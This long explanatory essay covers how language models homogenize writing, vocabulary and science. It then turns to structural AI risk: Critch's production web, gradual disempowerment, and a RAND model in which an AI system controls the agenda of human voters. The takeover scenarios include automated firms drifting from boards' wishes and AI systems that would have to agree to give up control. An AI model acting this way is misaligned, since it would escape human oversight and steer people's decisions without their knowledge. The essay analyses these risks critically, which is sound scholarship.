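Most people who ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time will read that time is a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for such a metaphor, 50 times each, and about 80% of the 750 answers included a river. Nothing is wrong with any of these answers, and their similarity shows only when someone compares them. There is no sign that anyone at the three companies decided how people should picture time.

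When cover letters became too similar to be informative, capable applicants lost out. Stories, scientific papers and even everyday speech may also be growing more alike, but it is harder to say who loses from that, or whether anyone does.

### Why many users get the same idea

A language model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so phrases and ideas common in its training text come up often. Everyone who uses the same model gets text drawn from the same probabilities.

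Training on people's preferences tends to make common answers even more common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and other works attribute this to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters have this preference even when the answers are equally correct, and collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem.

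A slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose the original model is k times as likely to give one answer as another, and raters' preferences put the likelier answer 0.2 × ln(k) points ahead. If one answer is twice as likely as the other, raters then choose it only 53% of the time. But if the penalty for moving away from the original model is 0.1, as in the earlier sycophancy example, training multiplies the odds by

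e^(0.2 × ln(k) / 0.1) = k².

The odds therefore rise from k to k³, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes eight times as likely. The table applies this to a model that can produce five metaphors for time.

| Time is a ... | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 78% |
| Thief | 20% | 10% |
| Weaver | 20% | 10% |
| Candle | 10% | 1% |
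| Train | 10% | 1% |

After this training, two strangers who ask for a metaphor get the same one 63% of the time, up from 26%. Ten people get two or three different metaphors between them, down from about four.

These numbers are invented, and real models can lose variety earlier. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through training. During training on example answers, Think lost 62% of the original model's diversity and Instruct lost 38%. Instruct then lost more during preference training. Particular examples can also affect what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring pattern in AI fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one model's training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse*, however, found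 that some models vary more than the texts they should resemble, and that further training can correct either too little variety or too much.

A user usually asks a question only once, so she can't see how similar her answer is to other people's. If she gets a river metaphor, it looks the same to her whether 40% or 78% of other people got one too. She could repeat the question 50 times, but she has no reason to if she likes the first answer.

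### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) provided early evidence of how AI use affects a group of writers. In the study, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without help, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers could use AI.

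| Compared with stories written without AI | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating (suits its readers and could become a book) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, on a scale of 0 to 100 | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The gains went mostly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test. Those who had scored high got good ratings with or without AI.

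To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the average of the other stories in its group. The increase of less than one point is larger than it looks, because the unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points. Stories by people with access to AI were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed fairly close to the suggestion they got.

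The writers rated their own stories about the same whether or not they could use AI. They apparently didn't notice that AI had improved their stories, and they couldn't have noticed that it had made the stories more alike. The writers could only request ready-made ideas from the AI. Discussing their own ideas with a chatbot might have had a different effect.

Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pools earlier experiments, found that people who work with AI produce more similar ideas in some settings, and that AI's effects on creativity differ widely between studies.

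### Other companies' models

Different AI models often give similar answers to the same open-ended request, so a writer who switches from ChatGPT to a rival may still get similar ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

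Schaeffer and colleagues think this evidence is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question would look alike by that standard. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61% in Jiang and colleagues' study. So the models do converge, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

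Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a thousand human writers might do so almost as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but left the answers out because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Even so, the results suggest that competition may not bring variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues examined answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models, 90% mentioned a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies' models may share training data or learn from one another's output, but they didn't establish the cause. Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, which matters when employers use them to screen applicants.

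Competition itself may make products more alike. In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling described two shops on a street that both end up in the middle, because each gains customers by moving closer to the other. If most people prefer familiar answers, companies that compete for their approval may all train models to give familiar answers. A company could try to attract customers with more varied answers, but a customer who reads one answer can't tell how varied the others are.

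### Words in papers and podcasts

Scientific papers show how fast a shared style can spread. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues examined more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024, comparing how often each word appeared with a projection from earlier trends. Their 2024 preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, reported that "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected.

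A new research topic can also make words more common. The words that suddenly spread during the COVID-19 pandemic were mostly about the subject, such as "respiratory", while those that spread in 2024 were mostly stylistic, such as "crucial" and "notably". Kobak and colleagues concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

This is a minimum, because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of these words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to raise it. Let h be the share of papers that would contain a certain word if nobody used AI, q the share that do contain it, and a the share that AI helped to write. At most, every AI-assisted paper contains the word, so q can't be larger than (1 − a)h + a. Therefore

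a ≥ (q − h) / (1 − h).

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33%, so AI had helped with at least 25% of them (0.17/0.67). By combining many words and searching full papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers that month showed signs of AI-assisted writing, including papers in which AI only polished a paragraph.

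Before 2023, authors in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used these words much less than authors in English-speaking countries. By 2025 the difference had almost disappeared. Many of those authors may welcome this loss of variety, since it makes it harder for reviewers to hold their English against them.

The projections become less reliable over time, partly because authors may pick up the words and use them without AI. Speech is a better test of this. Geng, Chen and colleagues found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) that such words were becoming more common in conference talks, but speakers may write their talks in advance. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and later extended their data to April 2026. They used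 software to select 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT uses especially often, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was 44% higher than the comparison predicted. It was 9% higher in a general sample and 7% lower in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the evidence was clear for only 13. The researchers found no similar change when they repeated the analysis with a false, earlier release date, which makes it less likely that the words were already becoming more common.

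They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to prefer certain words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Afterwards, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's preferred words 58% of the time and the alternatives 23%. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The test took place minutes after the game, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

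People can also stop using a word they had picked up. Use of "delve" declined from mid-2024, and in the general sample it ended up 35% below the comparison. By then, many people had heard that the word was a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less.

### Scientists who use AI

Papers can use similar words without studying similar topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examines the topics themselves. The researchers used a language model to search the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, and identified 310,957 that used AI.

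Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. But batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, and papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without engaging with each other's work.

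Scientists who use AI may have an advantage simply because ambitious, well-funded scientists adopt it sooner. The advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. The range of research may be narrower because AI needs data, and the AI papers were concentrated in areas that have plenty of it. A topic's popularity and funding made little difference.

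The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole may hardly have narrowed. Papers that share any method may also cover fewer topics than papers that don't, so it would help to know whether papers that use electron microscopes, for example, are just as concentrated. Most of the evidence concerns older kinds of AI, so the results for the years since ChatGPT are preliminary.

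*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI to papers that are more novel and more often cited, depending on how researchers use it. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result because, as with the stories, each paper can be more original than it would have been without AI while the papers together cover less ground.

### When the best choice is the same for everyone

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Their experiment showed the individual gain but didn't show that anyone was worse off. Each rater read only six stories, and a reader might need dozens of similar ones before getting bored.

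The shared loss is easier to see in research, with an example of a kind that the philosopher Philip Kitcher discussed in 1990. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment. Approach A has a 50% chance of working and approach B has a 30% chance, independently of A. One laboratory is enough to find out whether an approach works. If all ten choose A, the chance that somebody finds a treatment is 50%. If one of them tries B instead, it is

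1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%.

The laboratory that switches also benefits. It gets a 30% chance of making its own discovery, instead of a tenth of the credit for one that has a 50% chance. So if the laboratories know each other's plans, they have a reason to spread out. But if each has privately asked a chatbot for the most promising approach, all ten may choose A without knowing the others have too. Some of the shared loss therefore comes from ignorance rather than a conflict of interest, and a public list of current projects could reduce it. The list wouldn't make topics with plenty of data less attractive, because scientists can already see that those topics are crowded.

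### Getting the variety back

Rewording a request can make AI answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues told models, for example, to answer as a poet known for startling imagery. A measure of how many different ways the answers varied rose from 44 to 120. Among answers that fitted a clear category, the share that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so some of the new variety may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

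*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another method, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This works only if people pick at random. If they all choose the most probable joke, their jokes will be as alike as before.

Researchers have also tried giving different users different AI collaborators. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that varied personas can reduce homogenization. But according to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users, so a benefit found in one combination may not carry over to others. The stage at which people use AI also matters, according to research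 reviewed in *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026).

Users and providers can probably reduce the sameness, but they may have little incentive to do so. A writer who is happy with her first answer gains little by making it less like other people's, and if every writer used the same poet prompt, their stories might become alike in a new way. Jiang and colleagues argue that relying on users to choose the right settings puts too much of the burden on them, so developers should also change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that providers could add varied instructions without retraining their models. A provider that did so might get slightly lower ratings from people who prefer familiar answers, while most of the benefit would go to readers who never find out about the change.

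### Influence that nobody aims

A podcaster who starts saying "delve" has changed how she speaks because of a company's product, even if she has never used it and picked up the word from a friend. Nobody has threatened, deceived or overruled her, and she is no worse off. People have always picked up words from one another, and a teenager whose catchphrase spreads through his school doesn't gain power over the other pupils.

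Lazar's test leads to a similar answer. OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT differently and wasn't under anybody else's control, but one extra word is not a substantial effect on the podcaster. The effect on each speaker is still small even if a hundred million people pick up the word. In Lazar's election example, tiny shifts matter because the votes add up to one result that everybody has to live with. Word choices don't produce a result that binds everybody, so people who dislike "delve" can go on saying "explore".

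Research is more like the election in this respect. If scientists shift towards studying diseases with plenty of data, patients with other diseases may wait longer for a treatment, whatever they prefer. Hayward could call that power, but Lukes would call it a structural constraint unless a funding agency or a company could have made a significant difference. Nobody has yet shown, however, that any group of patients has gone without a treatment because of AI.

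The spread of "delve" doesn't pass Abizadeh's welcome test either. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted people to use the word, and its later models avoided it. In the picture game, by contrast, the researchers chose the direction. They wanted to see whether people would say "mug", and they could have chosen "cup" instead. By both Abizadeh's and Gilabert's definitions, they had power over the participants' choice of words, although the choice was trivial.

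A provider could do the same by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions, and it could choose words that matter more, such as "death tax" instead of "estate tax". If users were as unobservant as the people in the experiment, about 3% would notice. Nobody has shown that the wording would change their opinions about the tax. But to the extent that a provider can decide which words its users pick up, it has power over their vocabulary under Gilabert's definition, even if it never uses it. A provider that measured such an influence and chose to leave it in place would be in the same position as Lukes's suburban official.

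No provider has this kind of control over what all the models have in common. If OpenAI trained its models to avoid rivers, other companies' models would still offer them. A provider that chose its own direction would also become easier to tell apart from its rivals, so users who noticed and disliked the direction could switch.

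## Whole economies in which people lose control and nobody takes it

Discussions of AI risk often distinguish between misuse and accidents. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, the system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where one person could have behaved better or one engineer could have been more careful. They proposed also considering structural risks, which come from people's situations and incentives. Changing one agent's behaviour does little to reduce a structural risk. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

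This is nearly the reverse of Lukes's test for power, because a risk is structural to the extent that no single agent would pass that test.

AI can create structural risk even if it works as intended. Suppose it lets one country track another's missiles and submarines. The second country may then fear losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, and so feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. If a war followed, AI would have made it more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

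Incentives can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In early 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit.

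The engineers still made a choice, and so did whoever put them under pressure. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Lukes had a similar worry about politicians who blamed the system after Hurricane Katrina. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that if the category covers only risks with especially important structural causes, its boundaries will be vague. The Uber crash had both structural and non-structural causes, and calling it structural doesn't excuse anyone.

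### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how competition between companies could end in human extinction without any one person or machine being the main cause. In its first story, software companies sell assistants that study a firm's finances and staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do almost all of a manager's work. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.

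In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms trade faster and increasingly trade with one another. Together they form a "production web" that can supply materials, build factories and write software without input from anyone else. It sells people many cheap goods. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them content. Courts are no help because antitrust law requires evidence of harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the factories and can't shut them down. The factories eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

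Critch then changes the details, but all the stories end in the same way. In one version, firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But countries with looser rules attract more business, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose influence. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a new digital currency take over much of the economy within about a year.

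Critch calls what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, and his everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend gets distracted for a moment, the others keep walking and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different friends can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it. Critch thinks that, similarly, shutting down one AI company could be harder and less useful than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

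A robust process usually has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. In the production web, competition is the control loop. A firm that slows down to consult people loses business to firms that don't, so the economy keeps automating. Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent in its own right.

He gives two explanations of the disaster. One is that many agents each played a significant part, and the other is that pressure to produce gradually excluded people from control. He considers the two as compatible as chemistry and biology. He wants to address the first by giving every agent a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge, and the second by reducing the pressure. He also thinks that some of these processes are good, such as a proposed market in which companies would compete to regulate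 AI well.

The stories are weaker evidence of robustness than their number suggests, because Critch wrote all of them and had competition prevail in each. They show that the order of events needn't matter if competition is strong enough. Evidence that it is strong enough would have to come from real cases in which a government or an industry tried to keep people in charge and failed.

### Would automated firms still serve their owners?

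Several commenters on Critch's post thought he had left out a step. If each firm's AI system does what the firm's owners want, the owners should receive the proceeds and would presumably spend some on food and clean air. Competition can explain why firms produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine what people do with the results. One commenter asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board.

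Owners who spend money on themselves do grow more slowly than owners who reinvest everything. Suppose that the average owner reinvests 99% of her returns, while another reinvests a smaller share, s. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor of G, the second owner's share of it has changed by a factor of

G^(s/0.99 − 1).

| Share of returns reinvested | Share of the economy left after 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
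|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 69% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |

The percentages compare the owner's later share of the economy with her original one. One critic used the case in the top row and estimated that she would lose about half her share. By this formula she loses less than a third, and she would still be almost 7,000 times richer in absolute terms. The critic argued that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such a rich economy, so people could fall behind slightly and still pay for it. The bottom row shows how much the argument depends on that cost being small.

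Critch replied that the trouble would start with how boards supervise their firms. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly and corrects its course. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells it to meet less often. The system may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they don't reach an agreement. Critch notes that antitrust law, which keeps competitors from fixing prices, may also keep them from agreeing to slow down.

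He also objected to treating a system as simply aligned or not aligned with its owner's wishes, because small errors can build up. He gave the example that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied the same way is practically zero. After 10,000 steps, it is already down to 37%. But if a board meeting restored full agreement with the owner's wishes every 100 steps, agreement would never fall below 99%. The meetings matter so much in his account because the errors become dangerous only when nobody corrects them.

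Critch's main critic answered that a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what she wants is a standard case of misalignment. On this view, researchers should fix the system, while Critch thinks they should also work on how firms and countries can reach agreements. Another participant suggested that the dispute depended on how hard the check-ins are. If a few people could do a check-in in a couple of days, then a board that skips them has made a bad choice under pressure. If each check-in took a large fraction of the effort needed to train the system, the technology would be at fault.

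Another critic doubted that governments would fail to intervene. The critic argued that a few large powers already regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than extinction, that they have so far avoided nuclear war with one another, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. Critch replied that the early changes could be too subtle to get leaders to negotiate. A business culture focused only on efficiency might spread in one country, make it richer and more threatening, and push its rival to allow the same. In the same discussion, he put the chance that such a race ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a world takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%.

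Critch's account seems plausible for the early stages, when each board gives up a meeting or two and the damage is hard to see. It is less convincing about the end, because people would notice a shortage of oxygen, and governments that still controlled armies would have strong reasons to act. His stories therefore depend on governments losing the means to stop the firms before the danger becomes obvious.

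### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments might lose those means because they too depend less and less on people. Their argument concerns whole economies, cultures and states, and it doesn't require AI to improve suddenly or plan a takeover. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
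2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Each system affects the others, so a drift away from human interests in one can cause a drift in the rest.

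They conclude that if all these systems drift far enough, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and might even be unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A coffee drinker can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she has earned the money to pay them. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and firms would have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or public payments while most economic activity has nothing to do with them. In the absolute version, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and people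 can no longer afford necessities.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less responsive to its citizens. If it used AI for policing and surveillance as well, which it could, it would have fewer officers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

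The oil states are the best historical evidence in the argument, but that evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's dependence on its citizens may matter more for establishing democracy than for keeping it, at least over a few decades. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

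Culture is the least obvious of the three. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it would usually disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then play Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The Spiral Personas of 2025 spread through posts in a similar way. Both did limited damage and still needed people to post.

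The links that allow institutions to restrain one another can also spread harm between them. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, this would move the problem rather than solve it, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

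Lindblom described governments that give up reforms for fear of losing investment. The investors he had in mind were people, or at least worked for people. Kulveit and colleagues add that investment decisions might no longer reflect what any person wants.

### Who would be left with the money

Most critics accept that ordinary people could lose influence but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that states may care less about citizens whose work has no economic value, and that this could concentrate power among officials, executives and owners of capital. But it finds little argument that those people would lose power too if the AI systems kept following their wishes. A reader who commented on *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argued that if AI-run companies make huge profits and return them to shareholders, the shareholders can spend the money on whatever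 they like, as rich shareholders do now.

Defenders of the argument reply that owning shares may not protect people for long, because it is hard to hold a stake in the whole economy while new kinds of company keep appearing, and property rights protect people only if the state enforces them. They also argue that "aligned" usually means that a system does what its developer or user asks, within reason. Each system could do this perfectly while firms and states drifted away from what people want, because nobody asked any of the systems to look after the overall outcome.

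The critics answer that an AI system that served its user well would tell her, if she asked, that her present course would leave her with no influence. Defenders reply that a company that waits days for people to discuss that advice will lose to one whose AI systems decide in seconds. They also point out that AI developers already say they are building something dangerous because others would build it anyway. This supports the claim that knowing about a danger doesn't stop people from contributing to it, but it doesn't show that they couldn't stop. Kulveit and colleagues themselves argue that solving the problem requires far more than aligning individual systems, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

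Another objection is that people can lose relative power without becoming worse off. European aristocrats lost their dominance as industry grew, but many still lived comfortably, and most other people became better off. People and AI systems might likewise both gain from trade. This objection counts against absolute disempowerment only as long as people have something to sell or rights that others respect. The aristocrats had both, and the new industrialists, being human, needed the same food and air as they did.

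In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the overall argument and considers every known remedy horrible. That may be too gloomy, since the critics have identified a possible safeguard. If some owners or officials keep working control of their AI systems and are willing to use it, somebody still controls the economy. But this would protect everyone else only if those people were generous or others could remove them from their positions.

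### Three trustees and an AI system

Boards and governments could give up control so gradually that they don't notice. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this change using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a choice together. It is minimal if removing any one member would leave the rest unable to do so. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

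Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara are the trustees of a charity and choose by majority vote whether to fund a garden, a library or a clinic. Any two of them form a minimal decisive coalition. AI could then change the arrangement along the three paths in RAND's model:

- **Human disenfranchisement.** An AI system takes over Cara's work and the charity abolishes her seat. Ann, who is the chair, now breaks ties, so she can settle every choice alone.
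- **AI enfranchisement.** The three trustees stay, but the AI system gets a vote and breaks ties. It now needs the support of only one trustee to win, while the trustees can overrule it only if all three agree.
- **Agenda control.** The AI system has no vote but picks two of the three projects for the trustees to vote on. A project can win only if the system shortlists it and two trustees vote for it.

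| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions | How many include the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Three trustees vote | Any two trustees | 0 of 3 |
| Cara loses her seat | Ann | 0 of 1 |
| The AI system votes and breaks ties | The AI system and any one trustee, or all three trustees | 3 of 4 |
| The AI system picks the shortlist | The AI system and any two trustees | 3 of 3 |
| The AI system decides alone | The AI system | 1 of 1 |

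Agenda control is the hardest to notice, because people still cast all the votes. It can also be more effective than the table suggests. Suppose that the trustees rank the projects like this:

| Trustee | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Garden | Library | Clinic |
| Ben | Library | Clinic | Garden |
| Cara | Clinic | Garden | Library |

If the trustees choose between the garden and the library, the garden wins by two votes to one. The library beats the clinic by the same margin, and the clinic beats the garden. So a system that knows these preferences can produce any of the three results by choosing which project to leave out. Each time, two of the three trustees will have voted for the winner and may see nothing wrong.

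RAND's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An AI system that decides alone fits that description, but so does Ann after Cara loses her seat. A rule that all three trustees must agree also fits, because the only minimal coalition is then all three of them. The number of minimal coalitions is therefore a poor warning sign unless one also looks at their size and members.

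The model counts an AI system as a member of the group if its vote can change the result, even if it has no wishes of its own. But to say who has gained power, one has to know whose wishes the system follows. If the system that votes and breaks ties always votes as Ann tells it to, Ann can settle every choice alone, although the table shows three coalitions that include an AI system and none that consists of Ann alone. Kulveit and colleagues and their critics also disagree about whose wishes AI systems will follow. The critics expect powerful people to be directing the systems, and counting the members of a group can't settle whether they are.

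In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give it up, people might have lost the skills to take over, and it would be expensive to remove systems that so many organisations relied on. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system handles. If people override recommendations less often, they may have stopped thinking about them, or the recommendations may have improved. An organisation could find out which by slipping in a few bad recommendations and counting how many its staff catch.

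Moon and Boudreaux also recommend requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for matters such as military action and elections. The agenda example suggests this would not be enough, because the trustees could meet any such minimum and still choose only among projects the system had selected. The trustees would also need the right to add a project to the shortlist.

### Leaving the race alone

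A company that develops AI might say that it would gladly slow down but that its rivals would carry on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test can be applied to this claim by asking how much would change if the company stopped. Suppose that it does a fraction m of the world's risky AI work and that rivals take over a fraction d of that work when it leaves. Stopping then removes

m × (1 − d)

of the total. A company that does 40% of the work removes 20% of the total if rivals take over half of its share, but only 4% if they take over nine tenths. In the first case, it passes Lukes's test fairly easily. In the second, its excuse has some force, although a company with 40% of the work probably has other ways to influence the rest, such as supporting a law.

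If the danger comes from the most advanced systems, the company's lead matters more than its share. A company that is six months ahead can delay the next advance by at most six months by pausing alone, since its nearest rival will then catch up. It risks little by pausing for two weeks, because it will still be ahead afterwards, so a short pause is little evidence of whether it could leave the race. A better test would be a pause longer than the company's lead, which would show whether its customers and staff left, and whether its rivals slowed down too or overtook it.

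Governments face the same difficulty. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who thought the US would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. If every government followed this policy and could see what the others were doing, none would begin. But a government that can't see may assume that its rivals are building these weapons and start building its own. That would give its rivals a reason to build them too.

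That makes monitoring at least as important as good intentions. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, an agreement also needs a shared definition of the problem, a limit that everyone accepts, and a credible punishment for breaking it. As evidence that rivals can sometimes reach such agreements, they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both covered things that inspectors or satellites could look for. A training run is easier to hide than a missile site, but the largest ones need enormous data centres, so monitoring may not be hopeless.

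Competition can also improve safety. Critch mentions research on industries where companies raced to adopt better standards, or settled somewhere in the middle. This could happen with AI if customers avoided companies that had accidents, or if insurers charged them more, because the control loop would then put careless companies at a disadvantage instead of careful ones.

### Power that nobody picks up

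People might lose control of an economy without anybody or anything else gaining it. With some kinds of power, one party does gain what another loses. When Cara loses her seat, Ann gains the ability to overrule Ben. When a police force replaces officers who might refuse orders with machines that never do, its commander gains the power that the officers lose.

But the ability to bring about an outcome can also disappear. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each build a system that detects attacks and automatically responds with an all-out strike. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. Before they built these systems, either government could have looked at an alarm and decided to wait. Afterwards neither can, and neither has gained the ability to make the other wait. Both have lost the power to prevent a war, and no one else has acquired it. The outcome is the same if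 people watch the screens instead, under public orders to retaliate.

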